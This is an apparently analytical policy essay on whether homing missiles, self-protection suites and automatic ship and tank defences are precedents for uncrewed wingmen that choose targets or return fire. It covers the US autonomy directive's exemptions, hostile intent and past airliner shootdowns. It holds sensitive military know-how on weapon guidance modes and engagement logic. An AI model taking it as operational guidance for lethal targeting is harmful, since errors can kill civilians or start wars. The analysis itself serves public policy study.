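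How well the crew can make that assessment depends on how the missile is fired. Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile* quotes the RAF's description of two firing modes. In direct mode, the pilot selects the target through a sight on the aircraft. In indirect mode, the crew launches at targets it cannot see and must rely on someone else's report of what is there.

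### Spreading a salvo

If a crew fires six missiles into one area, all six might attack the same tank. Two of the three attack modes that Mulholland describes help to prevent this. In a column attack, each missile counts along the line of vehicles and attacks a different one, depending on the order of release. In an area attack, each of 3 to 12 missiles calculates a separate search area from the target position and its place in the salvo. In the third mode, a point attack, the missiles all search the same small area.

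These rules divide the targets among the missiles before launch, so the missiles don't need to coordinate in flight. According to Army Technology, the onboard software reduces the chance of two missiles hitting the same vehicle.

The RAF fired 22 missiles in trials, singly and in salvoes, at stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. Mulholland doesn't mention any civilian vehicles in the search areas. A commander who wanted to fire near a town would need to know how often the missile attacks the wrong vehicle, which a hit rate against valid targets doesn't measure.

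### Why Britain added a laser

Brimstone entered service in 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and would soon face them in large numbers in Afghanistan. Its radar-only seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement for those wars, according to FlightGlobal, so the RAF could hardly use the missile.

Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* says that the rules required a human to watch the engagement until impact, and that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same to the radar. SIPRI, by contrast, cites a report that the missile can recognise buses and cars as invalid targets.

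The two accounts may be compatible, because the missile could be good at separating tanks from buses and still be useless against insurgents, who didn't drive tanks. If its library had included pickup trucks, it would have matched a farmer's truck as readily as an insurgent's. Better radar images would not have solved this, because the trucks differed in who was driving and what the driver was doing.

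In 2008 the RAF obtained urgent funding for a second way of guiding the missile. A person points a laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflection using a sensor in its nose. The laser doesn't have to be on the aircraft that launches the missile, so one person may release the missile while another guides it. If a child runs up to the target, the person with the laser can move the spot away, as long as the missile still has time to turn.

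MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), a datasheet, advertises this "Operator-In-The-Loop capability" as a way to satisfy restrictive rules of engagement. The phrase here means that a human stays involved until impact, not only until launch.

But Britain kept the radar mode. FlightGlobal reported that while the RAF was using the modified missiles in Afghanistan, most of its stock still had the original seeker.

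### Libya and later wars

The radar mode's first known use in combat was on 15 September 2011, during NATO's air campaign in Libya. Tornados flew from Italy to Sebha, where NATO had located a large concentration of Muammar Gaddafi's armoured vehicles. They fired about two dozen missiles in a salvo, and observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, according to the British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011). Earlier combat shots in Libya and Afghanistan had been single missiles guided by laser, according to the same source.

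Defense Media Network gives a reported success rate of 98% for the more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya, which implies two or three failures. If that count includes the salvo, nearly all of the salvo's missiles must have worked. This is possible because a small warhead can wreck a vehicle without setting it alight. But the salvo was an easy test of target selection, because dozens of armoured vehicles were in one place and almost anything that resembled a target probably was one.

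The later British use of the missile that the government has described looks more like its use in Afghanistan than at Sebha. In February 2019 a Typhoon fired it in combat for the first time, at a boat moored on the Euphrates in Syria that the British had already identified as belonging to Islamic State (*RAF Typhoons use Brimstone capability for the first time*, 2019). The announcement doesn't specify the mode, but a human had certainly chosen the target.

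Ukraine may have let the missile search more widely. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power researcher Justin Bronk says the original variant can find and destroy vehicles in a grid its operators assign. Experts believe Britain supplied this variant, but its capabilities don't show how Ukrainian crews have used it.

MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) lists three modes:

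| Mode | Guidance | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laser | Static targets that show up poorly on radar |
| 2 | Laser and radar together | Fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings |
| 3 | Fire-and-forget | Several targets at once |

The newest version, Brimstone 3, keeps the dual laser and radar seeker and has a better battery that lets it operate for 30% longer after launch, according to Janes' *UK MoD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade*. A longer flight could let the missile search more ground, though the RAF may instead use it to fire from further away.

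*Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone* (Allison, 2026) reported in October that Brimstone 3 was cleared for operational use on the Protector, a large drone that a crew flies from a ground station. In December the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the Typhoon would have to wait until 2027 for the missile because priorities had changed, according to Libertad Digital's *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3* (2026). In the quoted answer, Pollard doesn't say which modes the Protector's crews may use.

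### Missiles that find aircraft and radars

Before firing a radar-guided air-to-air missile such as the American AMRAAM or the European Meteor, the pilot normally selects a single tracked aircraft. The missile's radar has too short a range to detect that aircraft at launch, so updates over a data link steer the missile towards a predicted meeting point, where it turns on its radar and locks onto a reflection.

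The missile therefore selects a radar return, which should belong to the aircraft that the pilot chose. This is less certain if updates from the pilot's aircraft stop. In 20 seconds, a target flying at 250 metres per second can travel 5 km in any direction. A seeker that switches on after such a gap may find a different aircraft first, and seekers of this kind generally cannot check whether an aircraft is friendly. Continued updates improve the chance of a hit and keep the missile on the approved target.

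Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions. A crew firing the American HARM can target a radar it has already detected, or a type of radar it expects in a certain area, in which case the missile selects the individual transmitter. Britain's ALARM, which the RAF retired in 2013, could climb and hang from a parachute until an enemy radar switched on, so the missile determined the time of the attack as well as the target.

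Israel's Harpy does this over a large area. It flies within set limits of time and place until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it. In his 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark uses the Harpy to show that a weapon can have built-in limits and still lack meaningful human control. It attacks only radars, but it apparently cannot hold off if people unexpectedly come close to one.

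Radars are easier to describe in advance as targets than pickup trucks, because few civilians operate the kinds that guide missiles. But friendly forces also operate them, and in 2003 an F-16 pilot fired at an American Patriot radar by mistake.

| Weapon | What the human has chosen at launch | What the missile chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Brimstone with laser | One target, which a person marks until impact | Its flight path |
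| Brimstone in indirect radar mode | An area and a type of vehicle | The vehicle |
| AMRAAM or Meteor with updates | One tracked aircraft | The radar return to follow at the end |
| HARM fired at an expected radar | A type of radar and an area | The transmitter |
| Harpy | Types of radar, an area and a time limit | The transmitter and the moment of attack |

### How far the precedent is accepted

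Weapons have found their own targets since at least May 1943, when an American torpedo began homing in on the sound of German submarines, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). Anti-ship missiles such as Exocet and Harpoon can fly towards an enemy formation and choose a ship, according to Unmanned Systems Technology. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a robotics professor, told a UK Parliament inquiry that modern missiles are "almost necessarily autonomous" because events move so fast.

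Official policies also allow for such weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the American directive gives fire-and-forget missiles as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. Enemark points out that Britain has reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent. By that definition, no missile in service is autonomous.

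SIPRI found that the vast majority of guided munitions only find and hit targets that people have already assigned. In 2017 it counted Brimstone as the only operational guided munition with some freedom to select targets. It excluded loitering weapons such as the Harpy from that category, and it seems to have judged the older anti-ship missiles differently than Unmanned Systems Technology did. Even so, its count makes it hard to treat every homing missile as a precedent for weapons that choose among unknown objects.

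The American classification has a similar limit, because it depends on whether an operator has selected the target or target group. A Brimstone salvo fired at a tank column that reconnaissance has found would probably count as semi-autonomous. The same missile sent to attack any armoured vehicle in a defined area might not. The US Department of Defense's directive covers munitions "capable of automated target selection" and excludes those that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. It could therefore cover a Brimstone in its radar mode but not in its laser mode.

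The main difficulty in extending this precedent is that Britain accepted machine selection only in particular circumstances. The RAF bought a missile that selected its own targets, but its rules of engagement prevented it from using the missile that way in two wars, and it paid to keep a human involved until impact. In Libya, it did fire a salvo of missiles that selected their own targets, because there was a large group of armoured vehicles to attack.

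### Area multiplied by time

A missile typically searches for seconds, whereas a wingman might search for hours. One rough way to compare them is to multiply the area in which the machine may select targets by the time since a human last judged what was there:

exposure = area × time

If civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre at a steady rate, the number arriving after the human's judgement is proportional to this product. The figures below are illustrative.

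| Case | Area | Time since human judgement | Exposure in km²-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile, into an area the crew has just examined | 4 km² | 10 seconds | 0.011 |
| A wingman, with a short order for the same area | 4 km² | 2 minutes | 0.13 |
| One missile, on the basis of older reconnaissance | 4 km² | 20 minutes | 1.3 |
| A wingman, searching for vehicles | 400 km² | 2 hours | 800 |

The wingman on the two-hour search has 72,000 times the exposure of the first missile. Suppose 0.1 vehicles that the software could mistake for a target enter each square kilometre every hour. On average, one such vehicle would arrive in about 900 launches of the missile, while 80 would arrive during a single search by the wingman. If the software mistakenly attacked one in a thousand of these vehicles, it would do so in about one search in 12, provided the wingman encountered them all and had missiles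 left.

The third row shows a weakness in the usual contrast between missiles and wingmen. A missile may search for only ten seconds, but if the crew relies on a 20-minute-old report, the exposure rises about 120-fold and exceeds that of the wingman with the two-minute order. The relevant measure is how recent the human's judgement is, and a crew that fires in indirect mode may have made no judgement of its own.

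This calculation leaves out some advantages of a wingman. It can carry better sensors, fly around a vehicle for a second look or refer the decision to the pilot. It can also return with its missiles if it cannot identify a target, while a Brimstone in radar mode has a few seconds to find a match and destroys itself if it finds none. For a single doubtful target, the wingman could well be safer.

An uncrewed wingman can repeat a mistake. If its target library wrongly classifies a type of tractor as a missile launcher, it might attack one tractor, then fly on and attack another. A Brimstone salvo can also repeat an error, since its missiles may share the same library, but the crew fixes the number of missiles at launch and the attack ends within a minute or so.

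### Which delegations to a wingman it covers

The precedent fits best when the pilot orders a wingman to fire a Brimstone into a small area that someone has just examined. The wingman replaces the crewed jet as the launcher, and the missile works as it did before. A human holds weapons-release authority for each missile, but no human selects the vehicle it hits, so a government that promises only that a human will decide on every weapons release has not promised that a human will approve each target.

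A Brimstone column attack distributes shots among tanks in a group that the pilot has approved. This is also a fairly good precedent for letting a wingman do the same with four enemy aircraft that it has tracked continuously. An AMRAAM or a Meteor sets a narrower precedent because it normally goes after one aircraft that a human has already chosen.

The two-minute order for 4 km² is a borderline case. Its exposure equals that of a 12-missile salvo in which each missile searches a separate 4 km² for ten seconds. However, a crew that fires a Brimstone has already decided to attack at that place and time, and the missile selects only which vehicle to hit. The wingman also decides whether and when to attack. The Harpy and ALARM offer some precedent for that, but they attack only radars, and each weapon can attack only once.

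The precedent does not cover the half-hour patrol order over the border. The order applies to a zone of 2,400 km², an exposure of 1,200 km²-hours, and software decides when to fire each missile. The precedent gives even less support to a long search for trucks or other vehicles that civilians also drive, because Britain stopped relying on the radar mode in a similar situation.

Missiles also set no precedent for a second attack by the same machine. After the first hit, survivors may surrender and medics may arrive, and the law protects both. A Brimstone missile has destroyed itself by then, so its designers never had to make it recognise these people. An uncrewed wingman that stays overhead with another missile would need to recognise them, or a pilot would need to look again before it fires.

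## Automatic self-protection and firing in self-defence

Combat aircraft already respond to missiles without waiting for the pilot, but only with flares or jamming. Some ships and tanks automatically shoot incoming missiles down. Air forces could cite both practices as precedents for an uncrewed wingman that fires by itself to defend its team, but how far the precedents apply depends on what the wingman would shoot at and whom it would protect.

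### How a fighter defeats a missile

A self-protection suite combines the sensors, jammers and decoys that an aircraft uses to detect and defeat incoming missiles. In Praetorian, the Eurofighter's suite, receivers in the wingtip pods identify radars by their signals. A separate missile warner has its own radar, with antennas in the wing roots and the tail. According to *Praetorian Today*, a description by the suite's makers, EuroDASS, the warner can detect both heat-seeking and radar-guided missiles, even after their motors have burnt out.

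A central computer then chooses the response. Flares burn hot enough to draw off a heat-seeking missile, and chaff, a cloud of thin reflective strips, gives a radar something else to follow. Eurofighter's *Help them see, keep them safe* explains that the suite can also jam, either by raising the background noise so that the aircraft is harder to find or by sending signals that suggest a better target elsewhere. Some missiles home in on the jamming itself, so the fighter can tow a small jammer on a 100-metre cable for them to chase instead.

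Self-protection suites typically have three modes. In manual mode, the pilot chooses and releases a countermeasure. In semi-automatic mode, the computer chooses one and the pilot consents to its release. In automatic mode, the computer both chooses and releases it. Scott (2023), in *Keeping Praetorian on Guard*, reports that the Eurofighter's computer can analyse several threats and respond to them fully automatically, and lists "authorizing specific jamming techniques" among its functions. The Eurofighter's software therefore already authorises some jamming, but not the use of a missile.

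Crews accept automatic countermeasures mainly because they have so little time to react. At a closing speed of 1,300 metres per second, a missile detected at 10 km arrives in 7.7 seconds. If the defensive suite needs one second to confirm the missile, and the decoys must be out three seconds before impact, 3.7 seconds remain. An alert pilot might manage to press a button in that time, but probably not while turning hard and working out which countermeasure suits the missile.

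An unnecessary flare also rarely hurts anyone, so crews can tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in a weapon. False alarms still matter, because flares can give away the aircraft's position, and an aircraft that uses up its decoys on false alarms has none left for a real missile. According to Scott, Praetorian's makers have proposed a warner that combines radar with infrared sensors, partly because it should significantly reduce false alarms.

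The makers are more cautious about software that learns. They have explored machine learning to recognise unfamiliar radar signals and choose how to jam them. Phil Liddiard of Leonardo, which leads the consortium, told Scott that they would introduce it as additional advice to the pilot, and only after making sure it didn't degrade the basic system.

Uncrewed combat aircraft will probably carry similar suites. Helsing says the software of its CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet shown as a mock-up, can integrate self-protection systems (Jennings, *Helsing reveals CA-1 Europa autonomous UCAV*). Automatic mode is almost unavoidable on such an aircraft because a message to the pilot and back takes four seconds in the earlier time budget, longer than the 3.7 seconds available.

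An automatic response can still interfere with the rest of the attack. If wingman B starts jamming, it may also jam its own link to the Eurofighter. If it turns away from the missile, it leaves the position from which the pilot approved a shot, and the approval may expire before the wingman returns.

### Guns and missiles that fire automatically

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American, British and Japanese warships, defends the area within roughly 1.5 km of a ship. In automatic mode it searches for approaching objects, calculates from their speed and course whether they could hit the ship, and fires at those that could. It does not check for a friendly transponder. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the gun's range in five seconds, so the crew can't approve each burst. They decide when to turn on the automatic mode, which is a form of approval in advance for a very small area.

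Most of the Phalanx gun's known failures involved objects its radar could not tell from a threat. In October 1989, the gun on USS El Paso destroyed a practice drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds hit another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett's gun fired at a cloud of chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had released against an Iraqi missile, and four rounds struck the Missouri. In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still in range.

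The 1991 accident is the most relevant to a team of aircraft because one ship's defence triggered another's. If wingman A released chaff near wingman B, an automatic interceptor on wingman B might treat the cloud as an attack.

Aegis, the air-defence system on many American warships and some Japanese and Spanish ones, can guide missiles to targets more than 100 km away. In most modes, software prepares the shot but an operator has to act before the missile launches. In the mode called Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets criteria the crew has set, unless an operator stops it. The crew can narrow those criteria, for instance to fast, low objects from one direction. Auto-Special is probably the closest existing precedent for the patrol order, since it can apply to aircraft as well as missiles.

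In the worst Aegis disaster, a person, not the system, authorised the launch. In July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the launch. The year before, two missiles from an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors.

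Supporters of automation can cite both cases. On the Vincennes, the computer had the airliner's altitude trend right and the crew had it wrong, and on the Stark, the automatic defence was off. But an automatic mode on the Vincennes might still have fired on the airliner, depending on the criteria set by the same frightened crew.

On land, Israel fits its tanks with a system called Trophy, which Germany has also bought for some of its Leopard 2s. Radars on the tank detect incoming rockets, and a computer fires a burst of metal fragments at any that would hit the tank. The fragments can endanger soldiers standing nearby. Trophy's designers built it mainly to stop rockets and guided missiles, and in October 2023 Hamas dropped explosives on Israeli tanks from small drones.

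As far as is publicly known, no fighter yet has an equivalent in service. The US Air Force has funded work on a small interceptor missile for aircraft. In 2019 a laser in its SHiELD programme shot down several air-launched missiles in a ground test, but the Air Force ended the programme without flying the laser.

A pilot would have hardly any time to approve the launch of an airborne interceptor. Suppose the suite takes two seconds to launch an interceptor, which then flies at 600 metres per second relative to the aircraft. It meets the incoming missile 2.3 km away. If the pilot takes another three seconds to approve the launch, they meet at 1.1 km, and the missile is less than a second from the aircraft if the interceptor misses. A laser that needs three seconds to destroy each missile could stop at most two arriving together, so a third would get through.

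### The aircraft that fired

The aircraft that launched the missile is usually much further away. Suppose it is 40 km from the team when the warning sounds, and the distance between them closes at 500 metres per second. If the team must fire back by 20 km, it has 40 seconds. The track already exists, so the only delays that apply from the earlier budget are four seconds for the data link and five for the release. That leaves 31 seconds, enough for two 15-second decisions.

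Firing sooner would not stop the incoming missile. A return missile closing at 1,300 metres per second needs 31 seconds to cover the 40 km to the enemy aircraft, and the enemy's missile arrives 23 seconds earlier. Return fire could still help if it made the enemy pilot turn away and stop sending updates to the missile, or if it prevented a second launch. But a missile 10 km from its target may already be relying on its own seeker, in which case it would no longer need the aircraft that launched it.

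At longer ranges, time pressure is a strong argument for automatic decoys and interceptors but a weak one for automatic return fire. It is a stronger argument for return fire at short range, because if the enemy is only 12 km away when it fires, the team may have to shoot back within seconds to avoid a second missile.

### The American exemptions for defence

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of most autonomous weapons but exempts several defensive uses. These exemptions all cover only attacks on materiel, meaning military equipment.

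| What the exemption covers | Must an operator supervise? | Limited to time-critical or saturation attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of installations with people in them | Yes | Yes |
| Defence of crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles | Yes | Yes |
| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Yes | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming | No | No |

In 2023, the Department of Defense added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Its 2012 directive had already exempted supervised weapons that defend manned installations and platforms, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 change made it easier to develop an armed ground robot.

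The new exemption refers to "vehicles and/or vessels" and doesn't mention aircraft. It probably covers an uncrewed wingman anyway, since the American military often calls drones unmanned aerial vehicles, and the text includes "remotely piloted", a phrase the military mostly uses for aircraft. DefenseScoop also read the exemption as covering drones.

If so, a literal reading would oddly let an air force skip the review for a wingman that shoots at enemy aircraft to save itself, but might require it for one that does so to save a pilot. A system that defends a crewed fighter is exempt only if its purpose is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A shot at an aircraft 40 km away is hard to call local, and it doesn't intercept the missile. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit.

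The restriction to materiel doesn't clearly prevent attacks on crewed aircraft. The directive takes its definition from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has traditionally counted aircraft as materiel, so a fighter could be a materiel target even with a pilot inside. Breaking Defense explained the restriction as allowing attacks on equipment but not personnel. That distinction is clear when the target is a missile, but an attack on a crewed aircraft is an attack on both.

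Whoever drafted the exemption may have been thinking of a robot boat shooting at attacking drones, with nobody aboard either. Pentagon lawyers may well apply it only to cases like that. Outsiders can't easily check, because officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

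An exempt weapon still has to pass tests and a legal review, and its design must allow appropriate human judgement. Officials have to document why the exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Unless the weapon only uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, its design must also let an operator stop an attack in time. A brief loss of contact may not breach that condition, since the condition concerns the weapon's design. But if a wingman is built to keep shooting after its link fails, its operators can't stop the attack, and the exemption should not apply.

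Officials describe the policy as stricter than its text supports. In 2026, one told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the exemptions are for weapons that can select and attack targets while an operator watches, which Just Security considers closest to having a human on the loop.

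When a whole team defends itself, it can also be unclear which machine counts as the weapon. The AI assistant in the Eurofighter might detect an attack, select a target and order wingman B to fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat software that commands weapons as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without a human. Under that definition, the assistant would need an exemption or its own review, even though it carries no missiles.

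The White House has ordered an update of the directive, and Congress may add its own requirements. In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would also require the Pentagon to revise the directive, while a Senate committee approved more specific rules that may not pass, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

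The exemptions concern how a weapon gets approved. Whether a wingman may fire in a given situation depends on the rules of engagement and the law of self-defence.

In war, a force doesn't normally need to invoke self-defence against enemy combat aircraft, because they are military objectives that it may attack subject to the usual precautions. Self-defence matters most in a crisis or on a peacetime patrol. It also matters in war when a unit comes under attack from something that hasn't yet been declared hostile.

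American standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent force. A commander may respond to either in unit self-defence if the response is necessary and proportionate. Unit self-defence is the right to protect the unit and other friendly forces nearby, and American commanders also have a duty to exercise it. Other states use similar terms but differ over how close an attack must be to count as imminent.

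A missile launch is normally a hostile act, but hostile intent is much harder to establish. The evidence may be that a fighter ignores radio warnings, turns towards the team and switches its radar from searching to guiding a missile. Self-protection suites supply some of this evidence. Liddiard told Scott that radar signals have become so complex that a suite needs algorithms to recognise them and work out which mode a radar is in. Liddiard also said that the mode helps to determine whether the suite should alert the pilot at all. If a wingman has permission to fire, the same estimate of the radar's mode could help to determine whether the wingman launches a missile.

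But pilots also use their radars to intimidate. In December 2025 Japan accused Chinese J-15 fighters of repeatedly directing radar at Japanese F-15s near Okinawa, while China said its pilots had used their radars normally. The Japanese pilots didn't shoot. If their aircraft had automatically treated the radar signals as hostile intent and fired, they could have started a battle between two states at peace.

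Even a missile launch may not reflect what a government intends. In September 2022, a Russian Su-27 released a missile near a British RC-135 surveillance aircraft carrying up to 30 people over the Black Sea. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that there had been a technical malfunction. Western officials later told journalists that the pilot had misunderstood a ground controller and thought he had permission to fire. The missile missed, and Britain resumed the flights with Typhoon escorts.

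If the officials were right, this was a real attack, and shooting back could have been lawful. It would also have killed a Russian pilot over a misunderstood radio message, and might have led to fighting between Britain and Russia. A human escort can at least consider those consequences before firing. An armed wingman programmed to return fire after any launch would have fired before British officials had established what happened.

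### Whether an empty aircraft can defend itself

An uncrewed wingman has no life to protect and no right of self-defence of its own. When its software returns fire, it carries out a commander's advance order. Where the legal test is whether a person honestly believed that an attack was coming, the test applies to the people who wrote and activated the order, because software has no beliefs.

The commander can defend the aircraft as property, the mission and any people who depend on it. American rules allow forces to defend military property as well as people, while other forces generally need specific authorisation before they may kill to protect equipment.

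The United States has been reluctant to kill people over drones. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate. After Iranian jets fired at a Predator drone in 2012 and missed, the Americans sent crewed fighters as escorts. The following year an F-22 pilot radioed the crew of an Iranian F-4 and persuaded them to leave another Predator alone. These cases don't settle what a wingman may do, because retaliating hours later is a different legal question from stopping an attack in progress, but they suggest that governments give an uncrewed aircraft little weight against human lives.

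The case for letting wingmen fire in self-defence is weaker still when they are meant to draw fire. Britain's Storm Fighter might serve as a decoy to protect crewed jets from incoming weapons, according to Airforce Technology. An air force that sends a wingman to be hit in place of a pilot can't easily claim that the wingman must use lethal force to protect itself.

The best reply is that losing a wingman can put people at risk. Wingman B carries the team's missiles, and without them the Eurofighter may be unable to stop the next attack. Opponents will also destroy uncrewed aircraft more often if they learn that they can do so without being shot at. Both points have some force, but they are arguments for protecting the pilot or deterring an enemy. In the example above, the pilot has 31 seconds to decide whether either purpose justifies firing a missile.

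### Four responses compared

A wingman could decoy a missile, shoot the missile down, attack the launching aircraft to protect the crewed leader, or attack it to save itself. One way to compare these responses is to calculate how probable the attack must be before responding does less harm on average than doing nothing:

required probability = harm from a mistaken response ÷ (harm from a mistaken response + harm a correct response prevents)

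The values in the table are invented for illustration. Losing a crewed fighter with its crew counts as 1,000 units of harm, and losing a wingman counts as 20. Decoys and interceptors each prevent half of the expected loss. Return fire prevents only 30% because the first missile is already in flight. Releasing a decoy by mistake wastes flares, which counts as one unit, and one in 50 interceptors fired by mistake destroys a crewed aircraft.

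| Response | Harm if mistaken | Harm prevented if correct | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy a missile aimed at the crewed leader | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Decoy a missile aimed at the wingman | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Shoot down a missile aimed at the leader | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Shoot at the launching aircraft to protect the leader | 1,000 | 300 | 77% |
| Shoot at the launching aircraft to save the wingman | 1,000 | 6 | 99.4% |

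The calculation assumes that a mistaken shot kills the crew of a friendly or neutral aircraft. It leaves out the risk of starting a war, which would raise the last two figures, and the military value of destroying an enemy fighter in a war that has already begun, which would lower them. Doubling the value of the wingman lowers the last figure only to 98.8%. The 95% threshold in the patrol order would therefore be high enough for protecting the leader but too low for saving the wingman.

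The precedent applies almost completely to decoys. The wingman would do what fighters already do, and an unnecessary flare is unlikely to provoke anyone. The designers mainly have to prevent the self-protection suite from wasting its decoys or jamming its own team.

Shooting down a missile goes further, but Phalanx and Trophy are good precedents for it because the intended target has no crew. The software could mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriots did in 2003. Setting a minimum speed for targets would help if the software applied it to the object's own speed rather than its closing speed, because two jets flying head-on at 500 metres per second each close at 1,000. A minimum of 900 metres per second would prevent the software from firing at almost any crewed aircraft, but also at missiles that have slowed down late in a long flight.

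Defending a leader 20 km away is also harder than defending the ship that carries the gun. Wingman B would have to distinguish a missile heading for the Eurofighter from one the Eurofighter has just fired. Attacking the leader's own missile with an interceptor would waste both weapons, though it might not hurt anyone.

The precedent for attacking the launching aircraft is much weaker, even when a pilot's life is at stake. A missile warner detects the missile, but the software has to infer who fired it. If the warner first picks up the missile at 10 km and two aircraft are flying near each other 40 km away, the missile's path may fit either aircraft. Auto-Special on Aegis ships does allow automatic fire at aircraft, but it is meant to protect a ship with hundreds of people aboard from an attack too large for the crew to handle.

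Supporters can reply that the lead pilot could not use the 31 seconds in practice, because the pilot is trying to evade a missile for the first 7.7 seconds and may be dead afterwards. This is a serious objection to relying on the lead pilot alone, but another pilot or the controller could take over the decision if the wingman's link to them works.

The pilot could also approve a conditional shot by selecting one tracked aircraft and ordering wingman B to attack that aircraft if it fires. The software would then judge only whether there had been a launch and which aircraft it came from. This would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions, because an operator selected the individual target and the wingman only timed the shot. It is probably the best way to combine a fast response with a human choice of target. With such an order, a wingman would still have returned fire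 after the Russian launch in 2022, so a government might allow conditional shots in war and forbid them on peacetime patrols.

No existing defensive system is a good precedent for killing a crew to save an uncrewed aircraft. Phalanx, Aegis and Trophy all protect people. A rule that let the wingman return fire automatically would also allow opponents to cause an incident by imitating missile-guidance signals near a neutral aircraft, or by flying at the wingman until its software inferred hostile intent. Human Rights Watch points out that the American directive lists spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure. In a crisis, a wingman could use its decoys, turn away and leave any decision to fire back to the pilot or the controller. If it is lost anyway, the government can still decide how to respond once it knows who fired and why.

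## Air-to-air combat compared with attacks on ground targets

The patrol order lets a wingman attack aircraft but not vehicles. Supporters of machine engagement often start with air combat, which they see as the easier case. They argue that few civilians fly through a combat zone and that a fighter has no civilian use. A target in the sky also has less around it to confuse a sensor, and a missile that explodes at altitude does little damage below. Aircraft move so fast that a human may have no time to approve each shot.

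*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) states that existing autonomous weapons generally operate where the risk to civilians is "very small", such as in the air or at sea. Its examples are Patriot, Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which defend against other machines under operators who can override them. These examples are weak support for an autonomous wingman that attacks crewed aircraft.

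The ethicist Nathan Wood (2025) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that in a war between regular forces, telling a lawful target from a civilian object is mostly a matter of recognising equipment. He says military aircraft are easy to recognise because they fly much faster than airliners and carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems.

DeSon (2014), in *Automating the right stuff*, suggests that the need for time to think may be the most important human limitation a robot pilot could overcome. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, name air-to-air combat as a central area of research on aircraft that plan and carry out whole missions. They warn that commanders may come to see the human as a bottleneck.

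The manufacturer Baykar says its Kızılelma will eventually patrol and intercept autonomously in designated airspace. According to The Strategist, this may mean zones where anything in the air is an allowable target.

### The airliners

Airliners do fly through combat zones. On the day a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, 160 airliners crossed the area before the authorities closed the airspace, according to the Dutch Safety Board. The board concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close it earlier.

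| Flight | Deaths | Identification | Traffic data | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | 290 | An operator on USS Vincennes reported a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft at the airport | The crew had a civil timetable but missed the flight in it | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Malaysia Airlines MH17, July 2014 | 298 | The launcher's crew probably thought it was a military aircraft | Airliners were crossing the area all day | Not known |
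| Ukraine International 752, January 2020 | 176 | A launcher near Tehran had its direction reference wrong by 107 degrees | The crew's message never reached the coordination centre | Under a minute or so |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, December 2024 | 38 | Russian forces were firing at Ukrainian drones | The airliner was approaching Grozny during the drone attack | Not known |

The US Navy's investigation of Iran Air 655 found that the airliner had been sending an ordinary civil code. The International Civil Aviation Organization added that the American warships had no equipment to listen to civil air traffic control. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain believed an F-14 was coming to join the gunboats.

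Iran's investigators blamed the loss of flight 752 on a missile crew's failure to realign its launcher after moving it. The error made an airliner climbing away from Tehran appear to be approaching from another direction. The crew fired without permission. Iran had launched missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Canadian investigators considered Iran's account incomplete but found no evidence of premeditation.

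The other two cases are less clear. No inquiry has published testimony from the crew that fired at MH17, and a Dutch court inferred in 2022 that they took it for a military aircraft. After the Azerbaijani crash, Kazakh investigators reported that metal objects from outside had made holes in the fuselage. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner, but the public still doesn't know what the missile crew saw.

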